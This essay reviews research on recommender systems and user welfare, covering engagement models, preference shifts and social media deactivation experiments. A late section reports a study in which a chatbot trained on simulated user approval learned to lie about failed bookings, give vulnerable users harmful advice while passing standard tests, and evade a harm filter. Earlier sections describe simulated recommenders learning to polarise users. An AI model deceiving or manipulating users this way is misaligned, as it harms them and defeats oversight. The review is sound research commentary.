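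Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem in a study of 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts by how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. In interviews, they built a feed for an invented character, such as an undecided 18-year-old, so that they wouldn't have to defend their own habits. They again favoured reliable sources.

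The researchers chose people who had engaged with low-quality news in the first task but gave it at most one coin in the second, and left out four who showed no such gap. The study therefore doesn't show how common the gap is. Inventing a character also may not remove the pressure to give a respectable answer. People may recommend serious news to an imaginary 18-year-old because they feel they should.

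Ratings have a similar weakness. In Anwar and colleagues' model, a user's rating of an item may depend partly on how tempting the item was. They make the plausible assumption that temptation affects ratings less than it affects choices, because rating something usually takes more thought.

Sometimes the reflective desire is the less trustworthy one. A gay man who grew up ashamed of his attraction to men may wish he didn't have it, but he would arguably be freer if he acted on the attraction than on the wish. As a milder example, the nurse may say in a survey that she ought to watch lectures. If the platform then shows her lectures and she is bored for a month, her survey answer is weak evidence of what she really prefers. It would be better to ask her again at the end of the month, when she has tried both feeds.

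## When more engagement means less benefit to the user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, introduces a mathematical model of people scrolling through a feed with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed the refill. Like the host, the platform's engineers in the model want to benefit users, but they can observe only how long people stay, and they take a long stay as a sign that people are getting what they want.

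### Two selves and one feed

The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and has had enough for the session with probability 1 − q. Items are worth v on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

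Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span". The two quantities govern different parts of a session.

The first part lasts until the reflective self has had enough. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. The second part is the overrun. The impulsive self carries the user into one extra item with probability p, into a second with probability p², and so on, which gives p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) extra items. Each costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

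expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking the likely overrun into account. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

### Four videos, two outcomes

Suppose an item is worth v = 3 while interest lasts, and the user's time is worth W = 1 per item.

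| Content | q | p | Expected items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

From the starting point, engineers could double the average session to four items by raising either q or p, but raising q doubles the user's benefit, while raising p halves it. Even a full record of session lengths may not be enough to detect differences in benefit. Content with q = 2/3 and p = 1/2 produces the same distribution of session lengths as content with q = 1/2 and p = 2/3, but the user's benefit is 5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

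If the engineers keep raising p, sessions grow to six items at p = 0.8, where the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user stops opening the app, and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks where the benefit reaches zero. To the engineers, this would look like a series of successful launches followed by the sudden loss of a heavy user.

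Real changes to a feed rarely affect moreishness alone. A funnier video, for example, may be both better and harder to stop watching. Suppose, then, that v = 3 + 2p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 now increases the benefit from 4 to 5, because the better videos more than make up for the overrun. After that the benefit falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.88, when sessions average nine and a half items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to p = 0.5, but session length rises smoothly through that point and so doesn't show where it is.

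### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content available is worse for the user than the most beneficial content, it must be more moreish, or have a longer span but a lower value per item, or both.

More engagement can also mean less benefit when the user isn't acting on impulse. In a summary of *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Raghavan gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. Suppose one clear video, worth 9, answers the question immediately, while a series of confusing videos, worth 2 each, takes four views. If the time spent on each video is worth 1, the clear video gives a net benefit of 8 and the confusing series gives 4. The user behaves sensibly in both cases, but a system optimising for engagement would favour the confusing videos because they get more views.

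Maximising engagement nearly maximises the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose p is never above 0.05, every v is within 0.1 of 3, and the most beneficial session averages four items. The theorem then guarantees that maximising engagement reduces the user's benefit by less than 1 unit, out of about 8.

The paper contains no measurements of real feeds, so it doesn't show whether TikTok or YouTube meets these conditions. It does show why the errors could lean in one direction, which the critics' case against engagement ranking requires. If engineers can lengthen sessions by making content more moreish, then choosing whatever lengthens sessions will tend to make content more moreish.

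A recommender can make this mistake even if its designer isn't greedy. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank feeds for the public good would make it too if she had only users' behaviour to learn from. Greed could make the problem worse, because a company that relied on advertising and knew its content was hard to stop consuming would have a reason to keep it that way. The advertising business is therefore only part of the explanation, and changing the business model might not solve the problem.

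### Adding a cat video

Anwar and colleagues study which item people choose, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues study how long people stay. In Anwar and colleagues' model, each item has an *enrichment* value, which is what it is really worth to the user, and a *temptation* value, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks whatever has the highest weighted average of the two. They can also choose one outside option, such as gambling or revising for an exam.

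Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 25% and temptation 75%:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Online gambling (outside the app) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the app recommends only the lecture, the user goes off to gamble and gains nothing. If it recommends the science show, the user watches it and gains 5. If it recommends the show and the cat video, the user picks the cat video and gains 1. Adding the cat video leaves the user worse off, whereas in the usual theory of choice an extra option can't hurt because people are free to ignore it. Anwar and colleagues point out that there is no limit to how much an extra option can hurt the user.

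Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar result for screens that offer several videos at once. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. But a longer list also gives the reflective self something better to pick, so the best list length depends on the content.

Anwar and colleagues' main theorem is that the best strategy for recommending items over many rounds needs no planning ahead. In each round, the software should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user will do something else instead. For the student putting off her revision, that may be a lecture so dull that she goes back to revising. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything about the user except which outside option is available at the time. Platforms know far less than that, so the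 researchers also worked out how to estimate the missing values from choices, ratings and a few facts about users' lives off the platform.

The researchers tested the strategy on 1,000 simulated users, and it gave them more enrichment than four simpler rules did. When the activities outside the app were more tempting and less enriching, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment alone, because users who were offered only enriching items left for those activities. The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the test shows that the algorithm works if the theory of temptation is right. Another test used real film ratings, but the researchers had to simulate the choices. They think their results apply more to YouTube and Netflix than to X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing.

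### Training the algorithm by refusing

Users can also change their behaviour to get better recommendations. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how patient they would have to be. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts. The software maximises engagement and infers what kind of user she is from the items she accepts and refuses.

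One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The songs keep her listening for longer, so if she always accepts them, software that maximises listening time will offer nothing else. Suppose they keep her listening for ten minutes and calm music for four. For calm music to produce more listening on average, she has to accept the singer's songs less than 40% of the time, which means refusing songs she would have enjoyed.

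Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Let calm music be worth 5 to her and the singer 4. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time and 5 every time after that. If she accepts, she gets 4 every time. Shirali expresses patience as the number of steps over which a person effectively plans, and proves that she will refuse only if this number is greater than:

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

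In this case it is 5/(5 − 4) = 5 steps. If the singer were worth only 2.5 to her, two steps would be enough. A user who looks far enough ahead loses a fixed amount while training the software, whereas a less patient user's losses grow with every recommendation.

These thresholds apply when the software would offer the tempting item by default because enough other users really prefer it. If enough people want calm music, they can get it from the start. The burden therefore falls mainly on users whose interests differ from those of the crowd.

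Suppose the woman can press a button to show that she doesn't want the singer, and that pressing it takes 0.1 units of effort. The threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because she can now make her preference clear and still listen to some of the songs. X's "not interested" button could serve this purpose, but only for people who use it. Shirali also assumes, for simplicity, that users know what each item is worth to them and that the software has access to their strategies. A real user would have to guess how her refusal had affected the software's recommendations.

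Users who act together may not hurt the platform. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models groups of users who give high ratings to items they would otherwise have rated zero, so that the software recommends those items more. If the platform profits from total engagement, the campaign increases its profits, even when the users mean it as a protest.

### Would badly served users leave?

Users' freedom to leave limits the harm from platforms such as TikTok, as their defenders may argue, but only weakly. Users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model do leave, so as long as they judge their expected benefit correctly, they don't expect to be worse off with the app than without it. At p = 0.8, however, the user gains nothing from an app that could have given her a benefit of 4. She could truthfully complain that the feed is much worse for her than it could easily be, even if she freely chose to stay.

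A company can also learn from departures that something is wrong. Suppose the app has a second user, whose time is worth 1.5 per item instead of 1. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.5, both people visit and each sees three items on average. If p rises to 0.75, the second user leaves and the first sees five. The average session grows from three items to five, but total viewing falls from six items to five. A company that watched only the average would count this as a success. To maximise total viewing, it would choose p = 2/3, where the total is eight items. The second user then gains nothing from the app, and the first gains 2, half of what she would get with no moreishness.

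Ichihashi and Kim (2022) show in *Addictive Platforms* that whether competition between apps benefits a user depends on how much time she has. In their model, making an app more addictive makes it less worth joining but harder to put down. If the user has plenty of time, a monopolist raises addictiveness until she is indifferent between joining and not joining. Two competing apps choose at most that level of addictiveness, and usually less, because she could drop one and keep the other.

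If she has only half an hour to spare, the result is reversed. A monopolist would get the whole half hour anyway, so it would gain nothing from addictive features. Two apps must split it, so each gains by being harder to put down than its rival, and she ends up worse off than under the monopoly. This depends on her using both apps. If she could join only one, competition would drive addictiveness to zero.

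*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models users who leave when dissatisfied but may return. If the chance of a visit rises in steps as satisfaction grows, the most profitable policy is either to bring satisfaction to the edge of a step and hold it there, or to always show the most lucrative content and let satisfaction fall. The company has more reason to look after users when a small improvement in satisfaction brings many more visits.

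How easily the company can win people back also matters. Calvano and colleagues give an example in which users engage more when lost users are harder to recover, because the company then works harder to keep users satisfied. They also note that being able to send notifications may make it easier for an app to bring people back. If so, notifications could weaken the threat of users leaving, apart from any effect they have on a particular evening.

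The objection has some support from theory. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier model creators who tailor their content to the ranking, and find that optimising for engagement can leave users worse off than recommending items at random. They infer that a platform that optimises for engagement may, in the long run, fail to keep its users in a competitive market. That gives companies a reason to stop, but users are worse off until they do.

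Software that chose among platforms on the user's behalf might make leaving easier. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) studies such a system, which relies partly on what platforms report about their own content and can check only the items the user consumes. The system is guaranteed to benefit the user only when the gain from having a choice outweighs the distortion in those reports. Even with such software, people may stay on an app that serves them badly simply because their friends are there.

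### Users who misjudge themselves

The argument that users would leave depends most on their knowing what an evening on the app will be like. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users must estimate their overall benefit accurately, though they needn't know p or q. Ichihashi and Kim likewise assume that people foresee how addictive features will affect them and stay away if necessary.

Suppose a man thinks that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. With the same values as before, he expects three items and a benefit of 3, but gets eleven items and a benefit of −5. If he never corrects his estimate, he will keep returning to an app that leaves him worse off than having no app. He may well learn from a few bad evenings, so the harm depends on how quickly people learn and whether the feed changes in the meantime. He may also start watching without deciding to, because a friend has sent him a link.

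Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that every further item is worthless once the reflective self has had enough, which could overstate the harm. This fits someone scrolling in a daze, but a person can enjoy videos that they hadn't planned to watch. If each extra item in the more moreish example were worth 0.5, the benefit would be 3 instead of 2. If each were worth 1, as much as the user's time, the overrun would do no harm. A hedonist and someone who cares only about reflective preferences could therefore disagree about how much the last hour harmed the woman on TikTok, even if they agreed on how long she stayed.

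The models also treat the feed as a series of independent draws from an unchanging supply. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this by arguing that even a long session uses up only a small part of a platform's content. This deals with the concern that good videos will run out, but not with the fact that the software learns during the session. If it finds more moreish videos with every swipe, p rises and the formula underestimates the overrun. Kleinberg and colleagues show that another simplification, that the reflective self's interest ends all at once, matters less. If that interest fades gradually, engagement and benefit still diverge, although session length then rises and drops several times as moreishness increases.

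*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a major short-video platform ran a campaign of sleep reminders, and both late-night use and overall use rose and stayed higher. A model with fixed content would predict shorter sessions on a moreish feed, because a reminder to stop gives the reflective self a chance to take over. The proposed explanation for the increase is that the reminders disturbed the recommender system enough for it to find content that matched users better. The experiment measured use, not welfare, so the increase could mean better videos, lost sleep or both.

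## Serving existing tastes and changing them

In the models of moreishness and temptation, what users want is fixed. A feed might also change what they want, which is the stronger version of the claim that ranking steers people.

When TikTok infers that a woman likes cooking videos and shows her more of them, it is serving a taste she already has. If months of these videos make her like cooking more, the feed has strengthened that taste. If a man becomes interested in wristwatches only after his feed shows him some, the feed has helped to create that interest.

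Serving a user's existing tastes and changing them can produce similar click records. Suppose a woman clicks on half of the cooking videos she sees in January and 70% of those she sees in June. She may like cooking more, or the software may have become better at finding the kind of cooking video she always liked. A researcher could distinguish the two by showing her a random sample of cooking videos in both months. To find out whether the feed changed her tastes, the researcher would also need to randomly assign similar people to different feeds.

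### Why the planning horizon matters

Suppose a user clicks on half of the recommendations she sees about topic A. She clicks on topic B with a probability of 0.3 at first, but a single exposure raises this to 0.8. A system that maximises the next click keeps showing her A. A system that maximises total clicks over three recommendations shows her B each time, because the expected total is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.9 clicks for B and 1.5 for A. The second system therefore increases her interest in B, although nobody programmed it to change her tastes.

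The system can choose B even when it gives later clicks much less weight than immediate ones. If it discounts each later click by a factor of γ, it still chooses B as long as γ is above about 0.46.

A one-step system can change tastes too. If a friend sends the user one video about B, B will then get more clicks than A, and the system will switch to recommending B. Showing A repeatedly might also make her fonder of A. But a one-step system isn't rewarded for these later effects, so it doesn't choose recommendations for causing them.

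### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a more general problem, in which an algorithm changes the data it receives. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks could score better by learning to predict its readers more accurately, by changing their interests, or by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

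In their terms, an incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *hidden* if the learning method wouldn't pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

The test was a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's reward should therefore defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did.

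Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward was unchanged. Programs that tended to cooperate benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored well and were copied more often.

They also simulated a news site where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader remained. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier influence, largely solved the problem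 in the game but not on the news site.

Randomised platform tests might create a similar incentive. They usually keep each user on one version of a feed, so if a version makes its users easier to engage, the extra engagement counts in its favour. A company could end up favouring versions that shift preferences, even if every model in its feed predicts only the next click. Longer tests are better at exposing clickbait, but they also leave more time for such shifts to increase engagement.

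### Estimating a shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that before companies release a recommender system, they use a model trained on people's past choices to estimate how it would change users' preferences. The company would then compare this estimate with *safe shifts*, meaning changes it is willing to trust. A safe shift could be no change at all, or the change that would occur if the feed were random, which the researchers call a *natural preference shift*.

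The comparison measures how much a person would have valued the items she chooses under the new system if she had her other, "safe" preferences. The system scores badly if the feed has led her to watch things she would otherwise have found worthless.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. These tastes started near 130 degrees and drifted towards those that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. Users with tastes near 80 and 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a system could get more engagement by moving users' tastes there.

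| System | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the one-step system, but the items users chose had about zero value when judged by their initial tastes. The one-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less. Adding the penalty kept tastes much closer to both baselines.

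The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the one-step system, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. Companies seem very unlikely to accept such a loss voluntarily, given that Meta told investors about a gain of just 0.15% in sessions.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering by comparison with what a system would otherwise have done. User tampering is *learnable* if a system can increase its expected reward by influencing users' preferences. A trained system *exploits* it if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. The three-step system above meets this definition because it shows B but would have shown A if exposure to B had changed nothing.

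In their simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles in a row to one of five users, choosing each one from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. When partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore loses 0.3 expected clicks at first, but once he reaches the limit, each left-wing article brings 0.35 more expected clicks than it did at the start.

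The system learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for another quarter and left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it served his existing tastes.

A much cruder system, which recommended at random for ten steps and then used only the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to the tampering strategy even though others got nearly as many clicks. It could also be reassuring, since a company that gave up tampering might lose little. However, the comparison is imperfect because about a third of the cruder system's random recommendations came from the opposing side, which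 accidentally polarised partisan users too.

All three studies used simulated users. The researchers wrote or borrowed the rules by which these users' tastes change, and set up the simulations so that a system could gain by changing those tastes. The results are evidence that learning methods may train a system to shift real people's tastes in a profitable direction if that is possible, but they don't show that it is possible.

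### Do feeds make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a well-known version of this accusation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He later repeated the argument about feeds in his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*.

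A platform gains from a user's predictability only if the user reliably clicks on something it can supply, since a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable. If a man clicks on 90% of cooking videos and 10% of football videos, a system that predicts this can average 0.9 clicks per recommendation by showing him only cooking videos. If he clicks on half of each, it can average only 0.5. Russell's claim therefore holds only if people with extreme views click more, as well as more predictably.

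It also requires that recommendations can make people more extreme, and that the learning method credits an early recommendation with clicks that may come weeks later. The effect must be large enough for the system to detect. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author doubts this last point, suspecting that noise and the larger gains from serving people's existing tastes would obscure any gain from changing them. The author adds that introducing someone to a new channel may give them information without changing what they want.

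Many deployed systems don't plan far enough ahead to benefit from a lasting change in a user's tastes. X's formula, for example, adds up predictions of how a user will respond to a single post. In *RecoMind* (2025), Pinterest engineers Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues write that large recommender systems commonly prioritise immediate feedback and that reinforcement learning at this scale is still rare. Their own system plans ahead, and in a live test it raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. But it plans only until the user leaves, so it gets no extra reward if a new taste lasts until the following week.

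Other systems consider longer-term outcomes. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that accounts for the long-run value of a user's relationship with each video-maker. When the company used it for 20% of its short-video feed's users in late 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Pinterest has trained a model to predict whether people will return to the pins they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) found that clicks on those return visits rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%.

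YouTube has been more open about trying to change users. In 2019 Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, said that a new YouTube algorithm called Reinforce could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. According to the New Statesman, the algorithm was meant to expand users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. If it worked, it may have made them harder to predict, which is the opposite of what Russell describes.

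Some companies do reward their software for behaviour that comes much later, which gives it an incentive to change users' tastes if it can. But the Kuaishou and Pinterest tests measured clicks, time spent and return visits, which can't show whether the feed changed users' tastes or just served them better. Russell is right that the incentive exists, but he presents its effect on people as an established fact. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, describe the evidence for such effects as mixed and complain that almost every paper defines them differently. Trials on real platforms are better evidence of these effects than either the incentive or the simulations.

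### Chatbots trained on approval

Language models are a parallel case, because companies can train them on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. They used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained the Llama model on both.

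Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs and claiming to have booked tickets when the booking had failed. The simulated users couldn't see the error message, so they rated the false reply higher than an honest one.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable, meaning that these users would approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from clues about their character and gave them harmful advice, while behaving well with the others. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A platform that monitored only averages could miss a similar pattern in its feed.

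The remedies worked poorly. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour remained. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so this harm didn't depend on long-term planning. The chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. In one setting that came closer to tampering, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The researchers admit this set-up is unrealistic,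 and none of the experiments involved real users.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, is about what happens to real users over months and years. It defines *alignment myopia* as training AI on people's immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. The paper contains no new experiment but draws on other studies. One followed cancer specialists for a year and found that AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. The paper also treats recommender systems as a warning, because platforms that moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value" mostly measured that value by retention.

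Denton and colleagues want longer horizons, whereas Krueger and colleagues treat short horizons as a possible safeguard. Both can be right, because the effect of a longer horizon depends on what the system maximises. Suppose topic A benefits the user by 2 units each time and topic B by 1. Over three recommendations, a system that maximises clicks will show B, and one that maximises benefit will show A. But if the system estimates benefit from the user's own ratings, B may again have the higher total once she has acquired the taste for it.

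### Teachers change tastes too

A music teacher might face the same numbers as the feed. Her pupil enjoys half of the pop songs he hears and 30% of pieces by Bartók, but she expects him to enjoy 80% of the Bartók once he has listened to a few pieces. If she plays him Bartók for that reason, her choice meets Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering. The definition may identify influence that depends on changing someone's tastes, but it doesn't establish when such influence is wrong.

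How far a recommender moves users from the tastes they would have developed with a random feed doesn't show whether it has harmed them. A good music teacher may move a pupil further from the tastes he would have developed by listening at random than a bad teacher does. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty for shifting preferences will count against some harmless systems, and they don't want software that tries to keep people's preferences static. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out a similar problem with rewarding a system according to a model of the user's original tastes. If a woman who had little interest in politics became interested on her own, her feed would still show her very little of it.

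Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system that has no incentive to change people's preferences from one that has an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because it leaves room for people to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. But it may still change people's preferences by accident, and some of those changes will be bad.

The pupil chose to take lessons, and his teacher can explain why she picked Bartók. If the music made him miserable, she would have a reason to stop even if he kept listening. An engagement objective provides no such reason, because under it a harmful taste scores as high as a good one that brings the same clicks.

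Parents shape their children's tastes without asking permission, and usually do nothing wrong. Nor does a user's permission guarantee that a recommender is serving her interests. A woman might ask an app to get her into jazz, and the app might do so only because jazz increases her watch time. If she comes to love jazz, she may not care why the app recommended it. But the app would have favoured gambling streams if they had kept her watching for longer.

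## What experiments on social media use show about users' welfare

In a *deactivation experiment*, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform and compare them with users who stay. These experiments study real people, whereas most studies of preference shifts use simulated users. They can show whether people feel better without the platform, but not whether a feed has changed anyone's tastes.

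### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), a randomly chosen group stayed off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The well-being results cover 1,637 people. The people who stayed off Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

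Participants' well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). That would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people past three or four of them.

After the trial, people who had left Facebook continued to use it less, and they valued it less than they otherwise would have. This complicates measuring Facebook's benefit by the payment users would demand to give it up, because a month away lowers that amount.

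Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks.

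| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| New position of a user who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Fall in daily time on that app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
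| Fall in daily time on all phone apps | 9 minutes | Close to zero |

The Facebook result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes they tested, but the Instagram result did not. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook helped about 22% as much and leaving Instagram about 15% as much.

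Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and anyone who checks enough subgroups will find a large effect somewhere by chance. But young women were an obvious group to check, because much of the public concern about Instagram is about them.

Fewer than 1% of the people whom Meta invited completed the experiment, so the results may not apply to users in general. The election may also have affected the results, although people who were more politically engaged did not benefit significantly more than others. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

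### Limits that users set for themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 to find out how much people would like to use a platform, which a deactivation trial doesn't show (*Digital addiction*, 2026). The 1,933 participants, American adults with an average age of 34, installed an Android app that recorded their phone use. At the start, more than half said they used their phones too much, while about 42% did not want to change their use.

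One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Over three weeks, their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They apparently valued much of their scrolling at less than $2.50 an hour. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

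The researchers also gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and the tool closed the app when the time ran out. Some people could then extend the limit at once, others had to wait between two and twenty minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. Setting limits was optional, but 89% of the group set one, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

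On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. This suggests that people's choices in the moment don't always show what is best for them, because otherwise they would have little reason to pay to restrict those choices.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song then fitted an economic model of habit and temptation to the results. They estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would have used these apps 31% less on average, or 48 fewer minutes a day. This excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

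The effects on well-being were much smaller. The payments improved it by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. The time limits improved it by 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Someone who judges welfare by reflective preferences could therefore see 48 minutes of unwanted use a day as seriously harmful, while a hedonist might see little harm in it.

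People can overuse social media apps and still be better off with them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song put the cost of poor self-control at about $20 billion a year across all American social media users. Estimates of the benefit to Americans of a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. These estimates fit the models of moreish feeds, in which an app can be worth having but much less valuable than it could be.

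The limits might work less well outside the experiment, because the researchers guided people through setting them and similar tools go unused on most phones. The sleep reminders on the short-video platform led to more use, which also suggests that prompts to stop may do little unless they are enforced. On the other hand, short videos have become far more popular since 2020, so overuse may have grown.

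### When everyone else stays

People may keep using an app that they could delete even if they are not better off with it. One reason is that people sometimes use an app more than they want to, as the self-limit experiment shows. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason, which would apply even if everyone had perfect self-control.

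*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) reports experiments with American college students that used real money to encourage honest answers. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When researchers asked how much students would want if most others on their campus also left, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would pay to leave together with most of the others.

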